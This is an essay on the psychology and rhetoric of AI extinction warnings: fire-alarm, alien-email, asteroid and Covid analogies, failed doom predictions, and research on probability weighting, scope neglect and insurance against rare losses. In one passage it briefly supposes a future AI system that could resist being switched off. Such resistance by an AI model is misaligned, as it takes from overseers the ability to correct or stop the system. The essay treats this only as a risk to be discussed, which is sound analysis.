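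There are two classic explanations for why people in a group ignore a warning. They feel less responsible when somebody else could act, and they may also hide their own worry while taking everyone else's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call the second effect *pluralistic ignorance*, and Yudkowsky builds on it. He points out that smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. He thinks people still leave when an alarm sounds because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

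He expects nothing of the kind for AGI, because people will be able to dispute every sign of it. The first impressive things computers do tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned something about progress in AI, but mostly that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. Experts can't be relied on to predict AGI's arrival either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one.

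Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel at which most of the famous AI researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers, one of them about unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. He concluded that they had not based their long forecasts on any worked-out model of progress.

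The essay's prediction has been fairly accurate so far. Yudkowsky wrote that, near the end, doubters would still point out that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and experts still disagree by decades about when they will match people at everything else. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as feats once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, and says that AI has achieved them without convincing most people that AGI is imminent.

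The essay's historical part is weaker. Readers on MetaFilter discussed it that same month, under the heading *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). One complained that Yudkowsky gave a couple of anecdotes about surprised experts and never asked how typical they were. Another said that AI had been ten years away for longer than they had been alive, and a third brought up nuclear fusion. To judge how reliable experts are when they say "fifty years away", one would need to count every time they have said it, including when they were right or too optimistic. Yudkowsky admits that people also said it when it was true. He claims that the experts felt equally sure either way, which would make their confidence uninformative.

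### Do fire alarms work like that?

Grace (2021), the lead author of the survey of AI researchers, wrote a reply that accepts that people hide their fear but disputes nearly everything about the alarm. People often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm is also ringing, and participants sitting with actors still stay in their seats. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait for somebody to tell them what to do, then respond readily to a person in a vest. Grace guesses that alarms mostly help by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, and triggering a rule that somebody in authority wrote long before, when writing it didn't look cowardly.

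If that is right, a fire alarm is something people build, and the lack of one for AI is partly a choice. Governments or companies could agree in advance what to do when a system passes a certain test. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who doubts that the danger is near, has proposed watching for "canaries", early signs that AGI is coming. A reply in *New article from Oren Etzioni* points out that this only works if there is enough time between the canaries' collapse and AGI's arrival, and other experts doubt there will be.

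Grace also gives cases in which people acted on ambiguous evidence without an alarm. In the 1970s, a few biologists began to worry about experiments that spliced DNA from different organisms. Their concern spread until scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions, though some colleagues objected to the end. Countries began banning the chemicals that damage the ozone layer after a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, well before anyone had found a hole in it. These are good counterexamples to the idea that people ignore ambiguous warnings until it is too late, but both problems were much easier than AI. Spray-can makers could switch to other gases, while a company that stopped building more capable AI would lose most of its business.

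A more basic difficulty is that there was no fire in Latané and Darley's room. Participants who stayed tended to say afterwards that they hadn't thought they were seeing smoke, and Grace points out that they were right. The experiment shows that being with other people can make someone slower to report something odd, which would be true whether or not it was dangerous. Grace lists things that a reader may be relaxed about partly from fear of looking silly: soil loss, nanotechnology, chemicals in paint, spiders, and the theory that Democratic elites drink the blood of children. Embarrassment holds back all of these fears, but only some of them deserve more attention.

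Students also had little to lose by reporting the smoke. One who was wrong would lose a minute and feel slightly embarrassed, so there was almost no case for waiting. If governments halt AI development and turn out to be wrong, they will have delayed medicines and much else. Yudkowsky offers a way for readers to check whether uncertainty is what stops them from acting. A reader who thinks there is an even chance of AGI within some number of years, but finds this too uncertain to act on, can imagine that everyone else on Earth also thinks so and agrees on the right response. If acting then feels much easier, uncertainty wasn't the obstacle. The exercise makes no difference to someone who objects to what acting would sacrifice, or to the argument itself.

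### An email from space

Stuart Russell's comparison concerns a threat that is decades away. In *Human Compatible*, he imagines a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity: "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years." Humanity's automatic reply says it is out of the office and will respond when it gets back. Henshall's 2023 TIME profile, *Stuart Russell*, retells the joke.

Russell is arguing against the idea that a danger thirty years away needs no work today. Yudkowsky used an earlier version of the alien comparison in his 2017 essay and added a useful test. He argued that anyone with a good reason to wait should be able to give a schedule, counting back from the landing, for when each piece of work should start, and that someone who can't is probably procrastinating. He had seen this in fundraising, where people who planned to donate "next year" quite often had the same plan a year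 later.

Russell's email gives humanity a date from a sender who ought to know, but the real forecast is much vaguer. Robin Hanson's review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, quotes passages in which Russell calls the arrival of superintelligent AI "inherently unpredictable" and gives a personal timeline of about eighty years, while allowing that a single breakthrough could bring it suddenly. An accurate email would read something like "We may come, perhaps in eighty years, perhaps much sooner", and plenty of sensible people would put off answering it. In Yudkowsky's version, astronomers can at least see the spaceship through their telescopes.

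The email also leaves out the aliens' intentions. One of the MetaFilter readers used the comparison to argue the other way, saying that preparing for superhuman AI was like preparing for an alien invasion without knowing what technology the aliens have, or whether they want to invade. Russell could answer that this is a reason to start finding out, and he asks for little more than that in his book. The email is a good argument for research but a much weaker one for a ban, because one would want to know more about the aliens before giving up so much to keep them away.

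The comparison also leaves out the fact that AI will arrive only if people build it. Henshall writes that Russell spent the first half of his career "hastening the arrival of the metaphorical aliens", partly by co-writing the standard textbook on AI. Russell's picture is too gloomy in one way, because it omits the simplest option, not building it. It also omits the main reason for inaction, which is that many people are paid very well to speed up AI's arrival.

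Russell thought the inaction had ended. He said that "humanity returned to the office" when describing the reaction to the open letter of March 2023, which more than 30,000 people eventually signed.

### The asteroid

A month after that letter, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023), whose Future of Life Institute had organised it, used a film as his comparison instead in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. *Don't Look Up* (2021) is a satire about climate change in which two astronomers discover a comet on course to destroy life on Earth. The president worries about elections, television hosts want the story kept light, a technology billionaire has the deflection mission called off so that he can mine the comet for minerals, and everyone dies. Tegmark wrote that "we're living the movie", with superintelligence in place of the comet, as Futurism reported.

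Unlike the smoke experiment, where nobody gains by staying seated, the film shows people benefiting from inaction, at least for a while, so somebody always has a reason to change the subject. Tegmark describes the responses to warnings about AI as denial, mockery and resignation, and all three are in the film. He also says that half of AI researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more, and argues that if astronomers announced a 10% chance that a large asteroid would wipe us out, nobody would wait for certainty before trying to deflect it.

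That seems right about asteroids, but the 10% figure is a problem for the comparison. To estimate the chance of an impact, astronomers measure an object's position on several nights, use well-understood laws to work out which orbits fit the measurements, and calculate what share of those orbits would hit the Earth. Anybody with the data can repeat the calculation, and every new observation narrows the range. In February 2025 the estimated chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%. Within roughly a week, further observations had cut it to almost nothing, without anyone having to win a debate.

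The figure for AI comes from people's opinions, so unlike an asteroid's path, it can depend on the wording of a question. In the large survey of late 2023, the researchers' median doubled when the question mentioned losing control of AI. Checking the argument oneself is also slow. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023), a physicist who reads technical papers for a living, describes setting aside a few weeks to decide what he thought about the risk. He needed several months to arrive at "a few observations".

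None of this shows that 10% is too high. An estimate that rests on judgment can still be the best one available, and someone who thinks it is about right has as much reason to act on it as if it had come from a telescope. But the president in the film has seen the calculation and ignores it because it is inconvenient. Someone who doubts the 10% estimate is in a different position, and Tegmark's comparison treats them alike.

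The film's astronomers also have nothing to sell. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when people inside AI companies say their product could end the human race, they are telling investors how important it is, as if the film's astronomers owned the mining company. This is a fair reason not to take an executive's warning on trust, but it applies poorly to people such as Yudkowsky, who wants the whole business shut down, or to those who resign from well-paid jobs to speak. A warning can also be true when the speaker has a motive for giving it, as it would be if an oil company warned about climate change to sell its wind farms.

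### Early 2020

Covid is the only one of the four comparisons that most listeners have lived through. In January and February 2020 there were very few known cases outside China. A few people who had looked at how fast the number was growing bought food and masks, and their friends laughed at them.

Suppose a country has 100 cases of a disease and the number doubles every three days. After fifteen days it has 3,200, and after thirty it has more than 100,000. Halfway through the month, the outbreak is only about 3% of its final size, and someone who judges by the current count will think there is plenty of time. People tend to project such growth as something closer to a straight line. The comparison supports judging AI more by how fast systems are improving than by what today's chatbot gets wrong.

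The lesson is persuasive because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress. But it takes many assumptions to conclude that this growth leads to catastrophe. Each new Covid case was the same kind of thing as the last, and doctors in Wuhan and Lombardy could say roughly what share of patients would die. When the length of task that an AI can complete doubles, the danger might double too, or it might stay near zero until some threshold and then jump. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) makes this complaint about a widely read essay in which the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer compared the present moment in AI with the first weeks of the pandemic. According to the article, Shumer could describe no mechanism of harm beyond lost jobs. It is fair to ask anyone who uses the comparison to describe such a mechanism, and others have tried to, as in the argument about aims and resources.

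Exponential growth also slows eventually. Covid spread more slowly once people stayed at home and later became immune, and AI progress may slow when money, chips or electricity run short. It is also hard to tell early on whether an outbreak will die out. Some people who dismissed Covid in February 2020 understood the numbers but remembered SARS, which had caused similar headlines in 2003 and ended with about 8,000 known cases.

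Covid also came up in the argument about fire alarms. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace's reply to Yudkowsky, thought the world's response to the pandemic refuted her view that people can respond to a danger without a single clear signal. Grace had already listed Covid among her examples, as a case of concern rising and falling in waves. Both can cite the response in spring 2020 as evidence. By April, governments had confined billions of people to their homes, which would have seemed unthinkable in January. That was very fast by political standards, but still several weeks too late for an outbreak that doubled every three days.

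### The same evidence used against alarm

Other people remember Covid mainly as a time when frightened governments did too much. *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026), subtitled "Rushed regulation is bad regulation", appeared on the website UnHerd on September 24, 2026, during the wave of warnings from inside the AI industry. Lind argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with whatever threats AI brings. He thinks regulators go wrong by treating AI as one technology rather than a tool with separate uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and national security. He notes that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who agree on very little, had both just said that existing law already covers dangerous AI.

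Lind's approach is a serious position on deepfakes or faulty medical software, but applied to extinction it mostly assumes that the risk is negligible. Courts punish companies after the harm, and if the researchers' argument is right, nobody would be alive to bring a lawsuit.

The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* makes a better argument from Covid. It says that when governments act to prevent a catastrophe, the usual ways of noticing mistakes stop working, because officials can present failures as necessities and keep their reasons secret on security grounds. The institute has long criticized Covid restrictions and is not a neutral judge of them. But the worry applies even if AI is dangerous. A government could be right about the danger and still pass a law that fails to reduce it, and nobody could easily tell, because the catastrophe hasn't happened either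 way.

Critics also cite old predictions of doom. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists several. In 1964 the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, but obesity became widespread instead. Writers in the early 1970s called a population of four billion unsustainable, and it is now eight billion. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, cites a warning from 1014, when Vikings were rampaging through England and Archbishop Wulfstan of York told the English that the world was "nearing the end".

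This argument has some merit. Someone who has heard ninety-nine failed predictions of doom is entitled to ask why the hundredth is different. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* adds that specialists tend to overestimate the risks in their own field, and that forecasts lose accuracy quickly as they reach further ahead. But the record is less clear than the lists suggest, for three reasons.

The most obvious problem with citing failed predictions of human extinction is that anyone alive to count them will find that humanity survived every time, whether the risks were tiny or quite large. Predictions of lesser disasters, such as famine, don't have this problem, so pessimists should worry about the ones that failed.

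Some predictions also failed because people acted on them. In the 1960s, plant breeders developed wheat and rice with much higher yields, partly because they feared famine. Governments banned the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, and its recovery is hardly evidence against the scientists who raised the alarm. But anyone whose prediction failed can claim that their warning prevented the disaster, even if nobody heeded it.

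Several "failed" predictions were also more accurate than they look. CSIS mocks a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, because Covid killed seven million, but that figure counts only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated almost fifteen million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, and vaccines prevented many more. The pundit's forecast was remarkably good for one made a year beforehand. Even Wulfstan was half right, since the world didn't end but a Danish king had conquered England two years later.

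### Do these comparisons persuade doubters?

In all four stories the people who don't act are fools, cowards or asleep. A listener who doubts the danger from AI will easily see that they are being compared to these people. Lind's headline does the same to the other side by implying that they are panicking rather than making an argument. Each of these comparisons explains why somebody disagrees, but the explanation would fit just as well if that person were right.

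There seems to be no experiment on whether this sort of comparison changes doubters' minds about AI. The closest evidence concerns the remedy implied by Yudkowsky's essay, which is to let worried people know that others are worried too. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* tested a similar remedy. People in every country studied underestimated how many of their compatriots held views favourable to climate action, by amounts ranging from about 7.5% in Indonesia to 20.8% in Brazil. The study therefore found pluralistic ignorance, but telling people the true figures had almost no effect. It may have made them slightly more willing to voice their opinion, though the effect could easily have been zero. One possible reason is that many participants didn't change their beliefs about what others thought. If so, the study is weak evidence about what would happen if they had. The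 result still suggests that publishing a poll is not enough to get people to speak up.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal and comes from people who chose to comment online. On LessWrong, a forum where many readers already shared Yudkowsky's concerns, one reader thanked him and said they had been waiting for warning signs and would now stop waiting. On MetaFilter, several readers were irritated, and one said the essay smacked of "we have to do something!" These reactions would fit the idea that such comparisons mainly help people who are half convinced, and embarrassed about it, feel free to take the concern seriously. That may be worth doing, as there could be many such people, but it differs from persuading someone who thinks the argument is wrong.

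One MetaFilter reader did change their view a little. They worked in data science, described themselves as no less sceptical of Yudkowsky than anyone else there, and were certain that general AI was more than five years off, but they conceded that, on Yudkowsky's argument, their certainty was worth nothing. They were impressed by his account of how AI keeps mastering tasks that people then stop counting as intelligence, which they could compare with what they saw at work, and didn't mention the smoke analogy.

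## Why people give unlikely catastrophes too little weight

Suppose there is a 1% chance that something will kill all eight billion people alive. The *expected loss*, meaning the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, is 80 million deaths, which is more than the world has in a year from all causes. In this example either everyone dies or nobody does, but the figure is useful for comparing a huge, unlikely loss with a smaller, more certain one. Even the median superforecaster's 2022 estimate of 0.38% gives an expected loss of about 30 million deaths.

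People who warn about AI often rely on this arithmetic, and find that a listener can accept every number in it and then change the subject. Yudkowsky collected possible explanations in "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He described about ten well-studied errors of judgment, most of them found in experiments on much smaller matters, and argued that people probably make them about extinction too. That seems a sensible starting assumption, but he wrote before psychologists began repeating famous experiments on a large scale, and some findings in this area have looked weaker since. Anyone who says that people give a risk "too little weight" also assumes that the risk is real, which is part of the dispute about AI.

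### Prospect theory predicts too much worry

Prospect theory, the best-known theory of how people choose between risky options, seems to imply that people give unlikely catastrophes too much weight rather than too little. In this theory, people multiply each possible outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability, and the weight for an unlikely outcome is usually higher than its probability. *Probability weighting* means treating a stated probability as larger or smaller than it is when deciding. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) suggested in *Prospect theory* that overweighting unlikely outcomes might help explain why people like both insurance and gambling.

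Thirteen years later Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a formula for the weights. For losses it is

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

where p is the stated probability and δ, which they estimated from people's choices, is 0.69. For a 1% loss, p^δ is 0.0417 and (1 − p)^δ is 0.993. They add up to 1.035, and raising that to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.051. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.051 gives 0.040, so people should treat a 1% chance of a loss roughly as if it were 4%.

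| Stated probability of a loss | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 95% | 85% |

The estimates come from 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median student thought a 1% chance of losing $400 was as bad as losing $14 for certain, although the gamble's expected loss was only $4.

Prospect theory also describes an opposite effect, in which people feel a loss twice as large as less than twice as bad. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates of both effects, applied to lives instead of dollars, imply that a 1% chance of losing eight billion people would feel a little more than twice as bad as the certain loss of 80 million. This applies a model of gambles worth a few hundred dollars far beyond the range in which anyone has tested it. Still, if prospect theory fully explained people's reactions,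 a listener who accepted the 1% would worry more than the expected number of deaths warrants.

Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that their probability weighting formula fits well only between 5% and 95%, and that outside that range people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. The formula turns a one-in-a-million risk into roughly one in 14,000. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) notes that, with weights like that, people would insure fully against sufficiently unlikely losses, even at premiums above the expected loss, but they don't.

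### When nothing has happened so far

The 25 students read the probabilities off a screen. Outside a laboratory, people mostly learn how risky something is by doing it and seeing what happens, which can reverse the effect.

In the 2004 paper *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between two options. Half of the students read a description of each option. The others saw two unlabelled buttons. Each press showed one sample outcome, and they could press each button as often as they liked before choosing one to play for real money. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among the students who read the description, 64% took the certain loss, as one would expect of people who overweight small risks. Only 28% of those who learned by pressing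 buttons took it. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

Much of the explanation is that the students stopped sampling too soon. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times in total, or about seven times per button. With seven presses, there is a 48% chance of never seeing a one-in-ten event. Of the students who learned from experience, 78% saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability.

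Craig Fox and Liat Hadar attributed this to sampling error. They argued that people respond sensibly to what they have seen, but that small samples tend to leave out rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, looked for an effect beyond sampling error. The dispute matters a good deal for the psychology of choice but very little for how people judge the risk of human extinction, because nobody has seen it happen.

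Someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years has done so about a thousand times without a disaster. That experience is good evidence about chatbots but weak evidence about a future system that could resist being switched off. The two kinds of system are easy to confuse, which may help explain why a published figure, such as the researchers' median of 5%, makes so little difference to people who have plenty of harmless experience with chatbots.

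### Too unlikely to bother with

Research on insurance began with the puzzle of why hardly anybody bought flood insurance that the US government subsidised. Kunreuther and Slovic (1977), in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, describe interviews with 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California. Many knew nothing about the insurance on offer, and many had little idea how likely a disaster was. A large number of the uninsured expected no federal aid at all, so the hope of a government rescue does not explain why they went without insurance.

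Slovic and several colleagues then tested the question in the laboratory and reported the results in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977). Participants imagined drawing a ball from each of several urns holding 1,000 balls. In one urn a single ball was blue, and drawing it meant losing 1,000 points. In another 250 were blue, and drawing one meant losing 4 points. For every urn, the expected loss was one point and the insurance premium was also one point. People bought more insurance against the likely, small losses than against the unlikely, large ones. The researchers found the same preference in a five-hour farming game in which players were paid according to how well their farms did.

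One explanation is that people treat any risk below a threshold of concern as zero. Kunreuther and Slovic thought this understandable, because people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and anyone who worried about every remote danger would get nothing else done. Participants also tended to see insurance as an investment, so a policy that never paid out seemed like a waste of money.

The urn result has not held up well. Theil reviewed the attempts to repeat it in *To Insure or not to Insure?*. One had found the opposite preference, and another had found no clear preference in most groups. Theil then asked 118 students in Vienna about similar risks, using money instead of points and losses per thousand instead of urns. About 60% insured against a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100,000, but only 28% insured against a one-in-four chance of losing 400. Theil concluded that the original preference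 came from the experiment's design. *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses*, by Laury, McInnes and Swarthout, also found that people bought more insurance against less likely losses when the expected loss and the insurer's markup stayed the same.

Some people may ignore unlikely disasters while others worry a great deal about them, so it is not safe to say that people in general ignore them. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4. The average bid was close to the expected loss at most probabilities, but when the chance of loss was 1%, the bids split into two groups, with some people bidding nothing and others far more than the expected loss. The split remained when the researchers raised the loss to $40 and ran 50 rounds. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes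 an experiment with much larger sums, in which many people would pay nothing and many others paid surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were vague, fewer people paid nothing and the rest paid more. How much a person worried mattered more to what they would pay than the probability did.

If people respond to AI in the same way, some of those who hear a speaker give a figure of 1% will round it down to zero, and the rest were probably anxious already. The result about vague probabilities is a little surprising, since people who warn about AI often assume that an uncertain number is easier to dismiss.

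The most practical finding in this research is that people are more favourable to precautions against a small risk when they consider it over a long period. Kunreuther and Slovic point out that a flood with a 1% chance each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. In the United States of the 1980s, a person taking a car trip had about one chance in 3.5 million of being killed, according to *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985). Over a lifetime of 40,000 trips, the chance of death was about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury was 33%. People who thought about the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts than people who thought about a single trip.

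The risk from AI can also be stated over a longer period. A risk of 0.2% a year sounds negligible, but over fifty years it comes to almost 10%. This calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is roughly true of floods. Few people on either side of the argument expect it to be true of AI. Most think AI will become either much more dangerous as it improves or safer as people learn to control it.

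### Eight billion is hard to feel

*Scope neglect* means valuing a loss almost the same no matter how many people or things are lost. In the standard example, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

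People often offer to pay about the same amount to save birds from oil, however many birds are at risk. One explanation is that they picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and this picture determines what they offer. Slovic and colleagues similarly observe that a plane crash with 500 victims moves us no more than one with 300.

The bird study has a flaw that people who retell it usually leave out. The questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of all the birds: "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". Someone who cared mainly about the population's survival might reasonably have seen little difference between them. The economist Richard Carson later reviewed many surveys of this type and found that in most of them people did offer to pay more for larger benefits, though often not in proportion. A related finding, that people give more to help one named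 child than to help a group described by statistics, has held up less well. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated a well-known version of that experiment with about a thousand people and, in a paper published in 2023, reported no such effect.

Scope neglect alone cannot explain indifference. A person who feels the same about 300 deaths and eight billion should still feel quite strongly about eight billion. But if "everyone dies" feels like one very bad disaster, then a 1% chance of it feels like a hundredth of a disaster. People discount fully for the small probability but hardly account for the enormous number of deaths that should offset it.

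Yudkowsky wrote that people who would never hurt a child may respond to the idea of extinction by wondering aloud whether humanity deserves to survive. He took this as a sign that they had begun to think about extinction differently from smaller disasters, more as a story or a philosophical question than as a great many deaths. He gave no experiment for this, but many people who have raised the subject will recognise the reply.

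### Fast growth and thoughts of death

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by a constant percentage. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that had gone 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 in successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. If the growth continued, it would be over 20,000. About two-thirds of people gave less than a tenth of that. In the spring of 2020 Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans made this mistake about Covid, and that correcting it increased support for social distancing.

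This is some of the better evidence in the field, and it fits the forecasts of AI progress that have turned out too low. But the bias affects people's sense of when powerful AI will come, so someone who corrects it may conclude only that its benefits will come sooner.

Another explanation is *mortality avoidance*, the tendency to push away thoughts of one's own death. Some evidence for it comes from Huntington's disease, which is fatal and has no cure. Most Americans with a parent who had the disease choose not to take the test that would tell them whether they will get it too. This choice can be rational, because a bad result would frighten them without helping them live longer. People may feel the same about AI if they believe they can do nothing about it.

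A more ambitious version is terror management theory, whose supporters think that much of human culture helps people cope with knowing they will die. In a typical experiment, participants write about either their own death or something harmless, such as television, and then judge two essays, one praising their country and one criticising it. If the theory is right, those who wrote about death should favour the patriotic essay more strongly. Many Labs 4 repeated one of the original studies in many laboratories, with more than 1,500 participants, and found little or no effect. Some of the theory's supporters dispute how the data were analysed. For now, it would be unwise to use this theory to explain anyone's view of AI.

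Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on messages, mostly about health, meant to scare people into acting. They reported in 2015 that such messages usually changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction, and worked better when they also told people what to do. A frightened smoker can stop smoking, but it is much less obvious what someone who has just become afraid of AI should do.

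### Would extinction be uniquely bad?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit considered the difference between the two wars very much greater, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and humanity might then have a future far longer than its past.

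The psychologist Stefan Schubert pointed out in a 2018 talk, *Psychology of existential risk*, that Parfit's guess about other people could be tested. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested it in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) with 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British universities, using a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of 99%. Participants agreed that humanity should prevent extinction, but Parfit had guessed correctly. In the American sample, fewer than a quarter of people who read the plain version thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater than the step from no catastrophe to 80%.

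The answers changed a great deal with the details:

- When the victims were zebras instead of people, a little under half chose the step to extinction.
- About the same share did when the catastrophe sterilised people and killed nobody.
- When the question reminded people to think about the long-term consequences, about half did.
- When it said that the survivors would go on to build a much better world, about three-quarters did.

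Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering when they think about human extinction. The deaths are less prominent when the scenario involves the extinction of zebras or the sterilisation of humans, so people more easily notice that a species has ended.

This study is doubtful evidence of a bias, though campaigners sometimes cite it as proof. The first step kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills another 1.6 billion, so anyone counting deaths should say that the first is greater. It is also a respectable view in philosophy that people who will never exist lose nothing. The finding also cannot explain why people neglect the risk of extinction, since the 80 million expected deaths at the start of this section are all of people already alive. Arguments about humanity's long future will leave many listeners unmoved unless they also think that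 the future will be good, but a speaker can make the case for preventing extinction without those arguments.

### Voters and officials

Ordinary people don't have to weigh every remote danger if their governments do it for them. Officials have specialists and the time to read their work, but they also have to win elections, which can discourage them from giving weight to dangers that voters ignore.

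In a 2009 paper, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared how American counties voted in presidential elections with how much the federal government had spent there on natural disasters. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, so a politician who wants to be re-elected does better to fund relief. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about fifteen dollars of later damage.

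Voters may be less foolish than this suggests. A family knows when it has received money for a new roof, but it can hardly know that a levee would have failed without preparedness spending. The study also compares counties that weren't assigned preparedness money at random, so those that received it may have differed in some unmeasured way. Even so, the incentive is probably worse for extinction than for floods. A town that has had two floods may start to ask about levees, but no voters would be left to learn from an extinction.

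In 2016 Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, made the broader argument that societies neglect extreme catastrophes so rare that no one has lived through one. He called this the "tragedy of the uncommons", in contrast to the tragedy of the commons, in which many people each take a little too much from a shared pasture or fishery and the damage builds up where everyone can see it. He gave three reasons for the neglect. People have no memory of a similar event to make the danger seem real. They grow numb as the number of deaths rises. And the threat of punishment deters nobody, because a large enough catastrophe would destroy the courts and governments that could punish those responsible. The last reason, unlike the others in this section, would apply even if everyone were perfectly rational. A company that can lose no more than its own value has too little reason to avoid an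 accident that would cost the world a thousand times as much.

Governments do sometimes act on unlikely catastrophes, though. In 1998 NASA, with encouragement from Congress, set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and it reached that goal a little over a decade later. It did so even though nobody alive had seen such an asteroid hit the Earth and few voters are likely to have cared. But the search had three advantages that slowing down AI lacks: it was cheap, astronomers could calculate the risk, and no industry stood to lose money from it.

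### People also overreact

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for more than twenty years that people often make the opposite mistake. When an outcome arouses strong feelings, he says, people focus on how bad it would be and stop asking how likely it is, which he calls *probability neglect*. His evidence includes an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, published in 2001, on what students would pay to avoid different risks. To avoid losing $20, the typical student would pay $1 if the chance was 1% and $18 if it was 99%. To avoid a painful electric shock, the typical student would pay $7 if the chance was 1% and only $10 if it was 99%.

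When Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from 41 causes, people overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases did, although diseases killed about fifteen times as many. They also overestimated some dramatic causes of death, such as homicide and fire. In related studies, the more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has estimated that this led to about 1,500 more road deaths in the following year.

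If Sunstein is right, people should exaggerate the danger of AI extinction, because decades of films have made it vivid. The poll in which 53% of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity fits this better than it fits the view that people neglect the danger. Perhaps people do both, exaggerating a danger while they picture it and forgetting about it the rest of the time. That would also fit the issue's low salience, and it might mean that a frightening message works only briefly. Laboratory experiments with gambles can't settle this. Direct comparisons of messages, like the Seismic Foundation's, are more informative.

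Yudkowsky's chapter includes a warning for people who, like him, argue that AI could kill everyone. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave a higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. Adding details to a story of how AI kills everyone can likewise make it more convincing but less probable. Yudkowsky also worried that people who learn about biases mostly learn to find them in their opponents.

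### When it is reasonable to ignore a small number

Some people who discount warnings about AI are not making a mistake. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) suggest in *Neglecting Disaster* that homeowners may be sensible to go without insurance, because finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort. Assessing the risk from AI takes a lot of both, since even Nielsen needed several months.

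A speculative estimate also deserves less trust than a measured one. Suppose someone hears a clever argument that the risk is 10%, but thinks only one in fifty clever arguments for disaster is sound. If they believe the risk is otherwise close to zero, they should put it at about 0.2%. The risk is still serious after this discount, because the expected loss is 16 million deaths. The probability would have to be about one in a million for the expected loss to fall to 8,000.

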